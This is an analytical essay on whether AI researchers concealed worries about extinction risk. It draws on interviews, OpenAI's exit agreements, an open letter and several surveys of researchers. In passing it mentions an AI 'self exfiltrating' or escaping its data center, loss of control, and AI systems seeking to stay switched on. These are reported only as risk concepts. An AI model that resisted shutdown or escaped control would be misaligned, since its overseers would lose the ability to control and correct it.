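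By his own account, he then changed his mind. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence, and in spring 2023 he signed a letter urging caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He told much the same story in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*.

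The discomfort can't fully explain why he had avoided the conclusion, since it was at least as painful in 2023, when he accepted it. Wishful thinking probably helped him avoid it only while the reassuring arguments still seemed respectable.

Bengio told University Affairs, in *‘We haven't yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024), that many others had been worried about the risks but "didn't speak up for fear of being judged". This is unusually direct testimony of preference falsification from one of the most respected people in the field. But he named nobody, and he had given a different impression a few months earlier in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity's Future”*. There he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that in machine learning the risk "was not a subject", and guessed, laughing, that the share of people paying attention had risen from 0.1 percent to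 perhaps 5 percent.

These statements don't strictly conflict, because Bengio wouldn't have noticed colleagues who hid their interest. Some may have confided in him after he went public, but he doesn't say so.

The 2024 University Affairs interview also shows how unreliable recollection can be. In it, Bengio said that "only a few nuts like me" had been urging caution while the risk never crossed other people's minds. But he had written in a 2023 essay that for most of his career he didn't think about harmful uses of AI at all. Krueger remembers him saying, after Bostrom's book appeared, that such fears came from reading too much science fiction, though he soon called the concern valid but not urgent. Bengio may have been thinking of a particular danger in the interview, such as companies using AI to manipulate consumers. Still, someone who read only that interview would wrongly count him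 among the early worriers.

### The price of criticising OpenAI

Some of the penalties that staff at AI companies faced were written into legal agreements. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling superhuman AI with him, left the company in May 2024. Days later the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI's profits that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left that spring, refused to sign. He said the equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

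Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed by the threat to former employees' equity, that he had not known about it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He promised to fix the problem. In *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024), a commentary on the departures, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the only remedy so far was an invitation to contact Altman privately. OpenAI soon dropped the promise not to criticize the company from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the agreement bound both sides.

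The promise covered only criticism of OpenAI, not all talk of extinction. A former employee could still say that AI might kill everyone, but it was risky to add that OpenAI was making this more likely. Fear of extinction had never been shameful at the company in the way it was at some universities. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) says this fear led to OpenAI's founding as a non-profit research lab.

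The secrecy makes it hard to judge how much the agreements mattered. Former employees who had signed could not tell anyone why they were quiet, so outsiders could easily mistake their silence for contentment. But some signers may have had no criticism to make, and others may have forgotten the promise or been willing to break it.

Current OpenAI employees also had the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Sutskever and Leike's team. He says that he sent the board a memo about cybersecurity after a major incident, and that OpenAI reprimanded him for it. The company later fired him, citing a leak of information that he considered harmless. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) reports his claim that the company told him he would have kept his job if he hadn't sent the memo. The memo concerned security, not extinction, but colleagues who believed him had reason to be careful about raising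 other complaints too.

### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024 a group of current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks ranged from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that could end in human extinction, and that company staff were among the few people able to hold their employers to account. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

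- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

Thirteen people signed, seven by name and six anonymously.

| Signers | By name | Anonymously |
|---|---|---|
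| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. So did two former employees, although OpenAI had by then announced that it would release people like them from their promise. They may not have trusted the release, or they may have been worried about future employers, friends at the company or their privacy. The letter is good evidence that some people inside OpenAI thought it unsafe to criticise the company openly. It provides little evidence of how common that feeling was, since most staff who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter or never seen it.

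Legislators in California and Washington later took up protections for AI whistleblowers. But such protections do little for a researcher who has no misconduct to report and only wants to tell an interviewer how frightened she is.

### Permission to speak

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, left Google in 2023 partly to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. An exchange on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2025 shows what researchers who stay have to consider. It began with *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, a post in which Samuel Buteau and Mateusz Bagiński argued that many people join AI companies to make them safer while privately thinking that the race to build superhuman AI is unacceptably dangerous and that a ban would be better. They said these people should state this view publicly, because governments and companies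 can't coordinate on stopping until support for it is common knowledge.

Buteau recounted a conversation he said he had had, in essence, with many friends at these companies. The friend first says that speaking out would mean losing face with colleagues, then that it might mean getting fired. This is an anonymised reconstruction by the frustrated party to the argument, so it is weak evidence about any one company. But it suggests that the friends thought of losing their colleagues' respect before they thought of losing their jobs.

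Neel Nanda, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of any company to sign the Right to Warn letter by name. He said that big companies let staff talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if they trust them not to say things that lead to a damaging headline, and that a researcher who causes trouble stops getting permission. Communications departments often insist on the right to edit a podcast, and hosts have a reason to agree because they will want to interview other people from the company.

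Nanda added that it helps to put alarming ideas in jargon. Researchers can say "self exfiltration" where a newspaper would prefer to say that an AI can "escape the data center". By his own account, he says only true things, is careful with the more provocative ones, and avoids topics where he can't say anything worthwhile.

Nanda defended all this as ordinary corporate caution. He thought listeners should assume that nobody who represents a large company in public is fully speaking their mind. But he admitted he felt "kinda sad" that anyone who took a recent podcast interview of his as completely frank might draw some wrong conclusions. If the test is what a reasonable listener ends up believing, he is close to the line between tact and preference falsification, although he explained his method publicly under his own name.

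His main reason for caution was the risk of losing influence. He doubted that a company would fire someone for stating their views, since that could create a martyr. He worried more that senior staff would see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers" and stop taking their advice, which he was sure had already happened to some extent. Someone who keeps quiet to protect their influence is acting strategically, even if that influence depends on a good reputation.

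Nate Soares, co-author of a 2025 book that calls for a halt to the AI race, argued that if a company won't let its researchers mention in passing that the situation is crazy, their presence there misleads the public. He also saw a huge difference between a company saying there is "lots of risk" and asking the world to shut down every AI company, including itself. He said several elected officials had noticed that nobody in the companies was asking for that.

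Their argument was mainly about preferences. Nanda said that he and his colleagues could already say a fair amount about the dangers being real. It was harder to say in public that the work should stop, and Nanda himself didn't support campaigning for a ban, which he thought had little political chance. He asked readers to remember that "disagreement is also a plausible hypothesis" before concluding that silent researchers were corrupt.

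Some company staff accepted the invitation in the same thread. An OpenAI researcher wrote that it seemed really bad to race towards superintelligence before anyone knew how to keep it from killing everyone. A colleague who opposed a ban defended the researcher's right to say so. A researcher who works on making Anthropic's models more capable called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and favoured a decades-long moratorium. He wrote that he regularly said such things at work and hadn't found that it hurt him much, though he expected other companies to be different.

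AI researchers don't all face the same penalty for speaking frankly about extinction risk. But LessWrong readers are unusually sympathetic to worries about it, and a comment there is far less exposed than a television interview. Nanda said he would be shocked if more than 50 company employees, out of thousands, publicly called for shutting everything down. Soares agreed that 50 might be hard to reach, but thought a dozen respected people in one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

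### A fear without an object

Another commenter had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and was apparently Richard Ngo, who wrote *Power Lies Trembling*. He remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly at OpenAI, and a weaker version at DeepMind. Looking back, he often couldn't find anything concrete worth fearing. Even when he hardly cared whether he stayed at OpenAI, he was scared of making people angry enough to fire him. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* (2024) quotes Ngo's mildly critical resignation message to colleagues, which said the past year's events had made it "harder for me to trust" that his work would benefit the world.

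The commenter thought that companies' fear of bad publicity works by a herd mentality, with almost everyone watching everyone else instead of acting on their own beliefs. If so, the fear could survive without any manager punishing anyone, because each person would take the others' caution as a sign of danger. It could also weaken a lot if a few people spoke honestly and came to no harm.

This memory may be a little unreliable. The commenter had changed his mind about the value of speaking out, and remembering his fear as mostly imaginary suits his new opinion. The fear may also have been more justified than he remembers. If he was Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, then for most of his time there the company's exit papers threatened people's equity.

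### Silence that hid no worry

Some researchers who said nothing, or who argued against caution, did so because they were not worried. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini recalls a dinner that OpenAI held around the time it created GPT-2, an early language model, to discuss what the new technology might lead to. Carlini went as Google's representative because he believed the model posed no serious risk and wanted to tell OpenAI that its caution was unreasonable. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2 only because it was too weak to do harm, and that the people worried about later models had the better argument. By his own account, he was not hiding any concern in 2019, though a reader who knew only his later view might guess that he was.

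In the LessWrong exchange, someone who works on capabilities at OpenAI said that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity. He then called the chance of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades "tiny" and said he felt good about speeding up the technology. A colleague who heard only the first statement would think he was frightened and disapproved of his own job.

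The people who have described the old silence are also an unusual group. Krueger says he initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, Bengio became a campaigner, and Aschenbrenner had a dispute with his employer. All three have reason to remember the pressure vividly. A researcher who never thought about extinction has no such story, so published accounts probably overstate how many people were afraid to speak. But researchers who are still too frightened to speak won't have published accounts either, which biases the record in the opposite direction. The stranger at Krueger's conference who said "not really" could have never thought about extinction or could have been too frightened to discuss it.

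## What do researchers say in surveys?

Researchers answering a confidential questionnaire have less reason to hide their views than the stranger at Krueger's conference, who was speaking face to face. If researchers were hiding a fear of extinction, more of them should report it in a survey than in conversation. Several teams have run such surveys, and their best-known results seem to conflict. In one series, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5 percent. In another survey, only about 3 percent of researchers named such a catastrophe as their main worry.

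### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, helped run a survey of AI researchers in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. All three rounds went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), covered 1,634 researchers, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). In 2022, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people and 738 responded, or 17 percent (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which expanded from two conferences to five, added a journal, and offered $50 for taking part. It received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15 percent.

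In 2022, AI Impacts promised survey respondents that it would keep their answers anonymous in anything it published. "Confidential" is more accurate than "anonymous", because the organisers knew whom they had invited and repeated some questions to people who had taken part before. Respondents had little reason to lie for fear of being laughed at by colleagues, but they still had some reason to lie if they distrusted the organisers or wanted to please them.

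Two kinds of question mentioned extinction. In one, respondents imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asked for the probability of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents got a version that gave the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and in 2023 others got the original version with a 100-year limit. Each question grouped extinction with other outcomes, so none of the figures is for extinction alone.

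| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | median 5%, mean 9% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | – | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | – | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | – | – | median 5%, mean 14.4% |

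The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, while a quarter gave it no chance. In 2023, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance on that question, and between 41 and 51 percent did on the three direct questions.

The last two rounds allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The 2022 round closed in August, three months before ChatGPT came out. The 2023 round was in October, five months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement. If researchers in general had grown more frightened in between, whether because of the new systems or the famous names on the statement, their confidential estimates should have risen. The mean answer to the direct question barely moved. Given the number of respondents, the true change was probably between a fall of about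 3 points and a rise of about 4. The mean answer to the question about long-run outcomes fell.

Respondents had taken the new systems into account. Their forecast of when machines would outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. They expected powerful AI sooner, but did not think it more dangerous. Bengio's change of mind was therefore probably not typical of the field by October 2023, and a general rise in private worry is a poor explanation for that year's public alarm. A few hundred researchers could still have sincerely changed their minds without shifting the average much. The two rounds also reached different people, although Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had published at the original two conferences answered much like everybody else.

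One confidential opinion did change a lot, but the change came before the statements of 2023, so they can't have caused it. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022, and was 70 percent in 2023.

All these answers are at least three years old. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that she had run another round in 2024 and that the results were "coming soon". In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and still used the 2023 answers to represent AI researchers.

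What researchers want, as opposed to what they believe, may have shifted recently. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, 35 percent of AI Impacts' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future, and 38 percent preferred faster progress. These figures can't establish a shift unless the two surveys' questions and samples match.

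### How much does the wording matter?

The table's median for loss of control is twice its median for extinction from AI by any route. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. No individual contradicted themselves, because each respondent saw only one version of the question. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, since only about 150 people had answered each version, or that it might arise because people often judge a specific story more likely than the broad category it belongs to. The gap reappeared in 2023 with 1,321 and 661 respondents. Chance alone would produce a difference in means as large as that year's less than one time in a hundred, so the second explanation looks better.

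The question about long-run outcomes shows a similar problem. In 2023, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9 percent, compared with 16 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment on the direct question. The first figure should be higher, because "extremely bad" is a broader category and respondents were already supposing that very powerful AI exists. One possible reason it was lower is that respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, four of them less terrible.

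How a question is asked can have far larger effects. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Karger and others (2023), in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Some first saw the odds of other rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked for a percentage. If AI researchers are equally suggestible, their answer of 5 percent may be a poor guide to how likely they think extinction is.

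In the AI Impacts document, Grace doubts that people who answered 5% meant something like one in a million. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, and it's hard to see how they would get to 5. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had time to compare it with other rare disasters, give similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her argument makes an error that large unlikely for most respondents, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones.

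Even a small gap caused by different questions can be mistaken for preference falsification. AI Impacts' respondents gave average risks of 9 percent and 16 percent in the same confidential survey, only because the questions differed. So if a researcher tells a newspaper that the risk is 9 percent, and her colleagues average 16 percent in a confidential survey, the gap alone doesn't show that she is playing down her fear.

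### The worry that comes first

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for such probabilities. They think it treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. The team, from University College London, asked an open question instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

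The team collected 43,325 papers posted since January 2020 in four AI-related sections of an online archive. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 randomly chosen authors of these papers, offering no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, leaving out people who had not ticked the consent form. Their published response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started. The analysed responses amount to 4.3 percent of the invitations, so Grace gives the rate as 4 percent when she compares the survey unfavourably with her own. About 77 percent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

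The team received 3,718 written answers to the open question. After trying software and finding it unhelpful, they sorted the answers by hand. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 for the full set. Each answer could go into up to three categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, describes the process in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgement.

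| Category of worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Unspecified safety fears | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4 percent is about 126 people. That figure depends on how the coders sorted the answers, because they gave "disempowerment" and "alignment and control" their own rows. AI Impacts' question covers disempowerment, and one version mentions loss of control. The last five rows add up to 12 percent, but the combined share may be lower because some answers may be in more than one row. Even at 12 percent, about seven in eight researchers were most worried about something else. Karanam found that the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

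The 3 percent and the 5 percent can both be right. Suppose 100 researchers answer both questions, and 20 of them put the probability of extinction at zero, 25 at 1 percent, 15 at 5 percent and 40 at 10 percent or more. The median is 5 percent, because the two middle answers, ranked from lowest to highest, are both 5 percent.

Suppose 100 researchers who have estimated the chance of extinction from AI are each asked to name their main worry about it. One who put the chance at 10 percent thinks that extinction, if it happens, is decades away, but she is nearly certain that faked videos will distort elections within a few years, so she writes "misinformation". If 37 of the 40 researchers most worried about extinction reason as she does, and the other 60 also name something more immediate, only 3 percent of the group name extinction, though nobody has lied or been inconsistent. If all 100 ranked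 extinction second among their worries about AI, nobody would name it.

AI Impacts' respondents had similar priorities. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much concern eleven possible problems deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

The combination is still a little strange. Five percent of the world's population is about 400 million people. A researcher who fully believed her own 5 percent estimate, and worried in proportion to the deaths she expected, would find it hard to rank misinformation as her top concern, even if only part of that 5 percent was for literal extinction. Most people probably don't worry that way, and a danger they expect soon may worry them more than a larger one that seems remote. But the mismatch may also mean that many respondents don't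 believe their own estimates very firmly.

The strength of researchers' worry matters because Kuran's model predicts that the most worried people will speak first. The UCL answers suggest that extinction was rarely the first thing on researchers' minds, even when they answered in confidence a year after the public statements had made the subject more respectable. If many researchers were hiding worry before 2023, most of it was probably mild. Mild worry is also easier to silence, since slight disapproval from colleagues might be enough.

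### Concerned about an overstated risk

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field asked AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10 percent) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, one of the conferences AI Impacts used, but the sample also included doctoral students, personal contacts and AI safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge.

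About 77 percent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Yet 43 percent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", and 42 percent thought that AI able to outdo the best human scientists was too far off to worry about. The first two figures add up to 120 percent, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

They weren't necessarily confused, since a doctor may think that newspapers exaggerate a drug's side effects and still want researchers to look for them. But a journalist could honestly quote the same person as a worrier or as a sceptic. Opinions were similarly mixed among AI Impacts' 2023 respondents. About 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In a smaller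 group asked a different question, 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. A researcher who sounds optimistic in public and gives a 5 percent chance of such an outcome in a survey may therefore be sincere both times.

Field also found that 63 percent of respondents knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. If Field is right, many sceptics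 were sincerely unconvinced rather than hiding their concern.

The experiment in the middle of the survey offers a little evidence that researchers aren't quickly persuaded. Each respondent read one of four texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell and an ordinary magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Field compared their ratings before and after, and found only small changes that could have been due to chance. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Russell's passage also didn't tell respondents how many of their colleagues accepted his argument, which is the information that drives a cascade.

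Fewer than twenty of the respondents worked in industry, and they were the group most inclined to call the risks overstated. This fits poorly with Coxon's description of frightened colleagues, but the sample is too small to show much about industry as a whole, and Field did not report how many of these respondents worked at frontier AI companies.

### Who refuses to answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought that almost any answer to those questions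 could be used to support alarm, and that few respondents were analysing the risk carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions left out how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

The objection about the assumption applies to the question on long-run outcomes. The direct questions about extinction don't contain that assumption, and they produced higher averages. Grace also points out in the AI Impacts document that half of the respondents rated everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. Neither reply fully answers Dietterich. Someone who believes that nobody can sensibly estimate the probability has no number to give, and writing zero would make them look confident that nothing can go wrong.

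His refusal also illustrates a second problem. If sceptics tend to decline and worried researchers tend to accept, the survey will exaggerate the field's worry. The response rate in 2023 was 15 percent, and the lowest figure for the direct questions was 41 percent of respondents giving at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or disempowerment. The true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 6 percent, if no non-respondents would have given such an answer, to about 91 percent, if all of them would have. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give it, the share would be about 24 percent, which would still be several thousand researchers.

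Grace gives several reasons to think the distortion is small. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not danger. About 95 percent of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction. Women were less likely to respond than men and gave less extreme forecasts, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate pulls the overall estimate down.

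She accepts that some people refuse because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that this might explain about a tenth of refusals. In 2024 she gave people a link for explaining why they had declined, and two of the twelve who used it said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this reason is.

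Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that the survey attracts junior people, who get less email and are keener to be heard. She also complains that AI Impacts leaves out the main AI ethics conferences. If she is right about seniority, the surveys provide the least information about the people whose public statements influence others most.

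### An estimate made on the spot

Grace's strongest evidence against biased participation comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people. About 10 percent said it had been a particular interest. Others chose "very little" (the form's example was "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). The median estimate for extinction or disempowerment among these respondents was also 5 percent. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared extinction, so enthusiasts can't be responsible for the headline figure.

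But the same result makes the figure weaker evidence of hidden worry. A researcher who can't remember ever thinking about the subject wasn't concealing a 5 percent estimate from colleagues. He probably came up with it while filling in the survey, and before then he could truthfully have told Krueger that he was "not really" worried.

The number still shows that most researchers don't dismiss the danger when they stop to consider the question. Someone who heard only conference chatter in 2016 might have expected them to. This gap between confidential answers and public talk could come from fear of colleagues, or it could exist because hardly anyone had asked.

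### The missing half of the comparison

The AI Impacts, UCL and Field surveys record what people say in confidence but not what the same people say under their own names, so none of them measures preference falsification directly.

In reporting the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues thank participants who agreed to be named, including Yoshua Bengio and Neel Nanda. Both have discussed the dangers of AI at length in public, and both presumably gave AI Impacts an estimate in confidence. Outsiders can't compare their public statements with their survey answers, because the survey keeps each person's answers anonymous, as it must for people to answer frankly.

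Comparing group averages also can't show whether researchers misstate their beliefs in public, because those who give interviews may differ from those surveyed. Suppose the average estimate is 16 percent both in a confidential survey and among researchers who give figures in interviews. The interviewed researchers might privately believe 5 percent and be exaggerating, or, if journalists mostly seek out unusually worried people, they might believe 30 percent and be understating it.

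An experiment could separate these possibilities by asking researchers the same question and telling a random half that their answers would appear under their names. If the anonymous half averaged 16 percent, an average of 8 in the named half would mean that being named lowers the risk researchers report, while an average of 24 would mean that it raises it. The organisers would also have to count refusals in each half, because some people would rather not answer than put their name to a number. Less direct methods include asking people to guess their colleagues' answers, as the NLP Community Metasurvey did with language-processing researchers, and using list experiments, which conceal each person's answer within a total.

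## Do researchers misjudge what their colleagues believe?

A researcher who fears extinction may keep quiet because she underestimates how many of her colleagues agree with her. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most of a group makes this kind of mistake. A survey can test for it by asking people what they think and how many of their colleagues they expect to agree.

The best evidence on AI researchers comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which a team based mainly at New York University ran in May and June 2022. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of AI that deals with human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The team took the idea from a survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers. The team's longer 2022 preprint, which has the same title, quotes the two philosophers' suspicion that a field's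 received wisdom may come from "what most people think most people think".

### Guessing the answers

The target group was the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group, about 5 percent of its members. Respondents read a series of strongly worded statements and chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". They had no neutral option, but they could say that a question was ill-posed or that they didn't know enough.

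After each batch of statements, respondents guessed what percentage of the target group would agree at least weakly, choosing one of five bands from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent. To average the guesses, Michael and colleagues used the midpoint of each band, so a guess of 20–40 percent counted as 30 percent.

One batch covered major risks and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The organisers told respondents to use their own preferred definition of AGI.

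| Statement, in brief | Average guess | Share who agreed | Error in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% | 2 points too low |
| Recent work on large models is a significant step towards AGI | 57% | 57% | none |
| Automation by AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% | 16 points too low |
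| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% | 1 point too high |

The average guess on the last statement was slightly above 36 percent, by a margin too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size. If many NLP researchers had been hiding a fear of catastrophe from one another, the average guess should have been well below 36 percent.

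Respondents underestimated how many of their colleagues expected an upheaval, but this is weak evidence of hidden worry, because people can look forward to an upheaval. They also underestimated their colleagues' optimism. About 87 percent thought that future NLP research would be good for the world on balance, but the average guess was 71 percent.

Some of these errors may come from respondents who had no idea what their colleagues thought. People in that position tend to guess near 50 percent, which pulls the average guess towards the middle. This could account for much of the 16-point error. It could also make the guesses about AGI look better informed than they were, since the true figures happened to be close to 50 percent. It doesn't explain the 37 percent figure well, because respondents seem to have known that fear of catastrophe was a minority view and roughly how large the minority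 was.

The method can detect when people underestimate how common an opinion is. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value, while the average guess was 48 percent. In the preprint, Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may be less likely to voice their criticism in public. Respondents made their largest error by overestimating agreement. Only 17 percent believed that making existing systems bigger would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average guess was 47 percent. Despite these large errors, respondents were about right about their colleagues' views on catastrophe, which counts against widespread pluralistic ignorance on that subject in 2022.

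### Right on average

The average guess can be fairly accurate even when many individual guesses are not. When respondents guessed how many colleagues wanted governments to regulate NLP systems, their average of 35 percent was fairly close to the actual 41 percent, yet 31 percent of them chose the lowest band. Across the whole survey, people who said they were completely confident in their guesses were off by an average of 21 points, slightly more than the 18.5 points for those who were only slightly confident. Part of this error arises because guesses were measured from the midpoint of the chosen band, but that could put someone who picked the correct band off by at most 10 points.

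The average also combines the guesses of worried and unworried researchers, but whether worried researchers speak depends on their own guesses. Suppose the 36 percent who thought a catastrophe plausible had guessed 25 percent, and everyone else had guessed 44. The average would still be 37, even though the worried researchers would have underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them.

The opposite pattern is at least as likely, because people often overestimate how many others share their opinions. A forecasting contest held between June and October 2022 provides some evidence. The organisers' post *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the participants as experts on various global risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In some cases participants also predicted one another's forecasts and earned rewards for accuracy, according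 to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated others' long-range forecasts of it. Few participants were AI researchers of the kind Michael and colleagues surveyed, but the result weakens the assumption that worried people feel isolated.

A researcher who knows exactly what her colleagues believe may still have good reason to keep quiet. If a third of them share her fear of extinction, two-thirds don't, and the head of her department may be in that majority. Accurate guesses would rule out only one cause of preference falsification, the mistaken belief that one is alone.

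It is also unclear what the 36 percent were agreeing to. An all-out nuclear war might leave many survivors, so the statement isn't about extinction. Some respondents told the organisers that the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others disliked the suggestion that AI systems make decisions. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by a member of the team, mentions that some people had in mind an AI system that malfunctions in unfamiliar conditions and sets off a weapons launch. A reader pointed out that "plausible" could mean a chance of at least 1 percent to one person and "not completely impossible" to another.

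Michael and colleagues accept that this vagueness makes the percentages hard to interpret, and that some answers may signal which camp a person belongs to rather than report a considered belief. They argue that comparing the percentages with the guesses is still meaningful because the same vagueness affects both. This seems right as long as respondents assumed their colleagues would read the statement as they did.

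### A survey that spread through Twitter

About 58 percent of the respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of members of the field's main professional association. Only 8 percent lived in Asia or the Pacific, compared with 26 percent of members. About three-quarters followed or posted NLP content on Twitter, which was also where respondents most often heard about the survey. Nearly three-quarters worked in universities.

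This matters more when a survey asks people to guess their colleagues' views than in an ordinary opinion poll. People who read the same arguments on the same website may predict one another well, but do much worse with colleagues in Beijing or at a company whose staff rarely post. The close match on catastrophe may therefore show only that American academics on Twitter could predict one another's views.

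The survey also closed five months before ChatGPT came out, so it is a useful measurement from before the 2023 statements, but there is no matching one from afterwards. Recent large surveys have focused on other questions. O'Donovan and colleagues, for example, designed theirs to study researchers' own attitudes.

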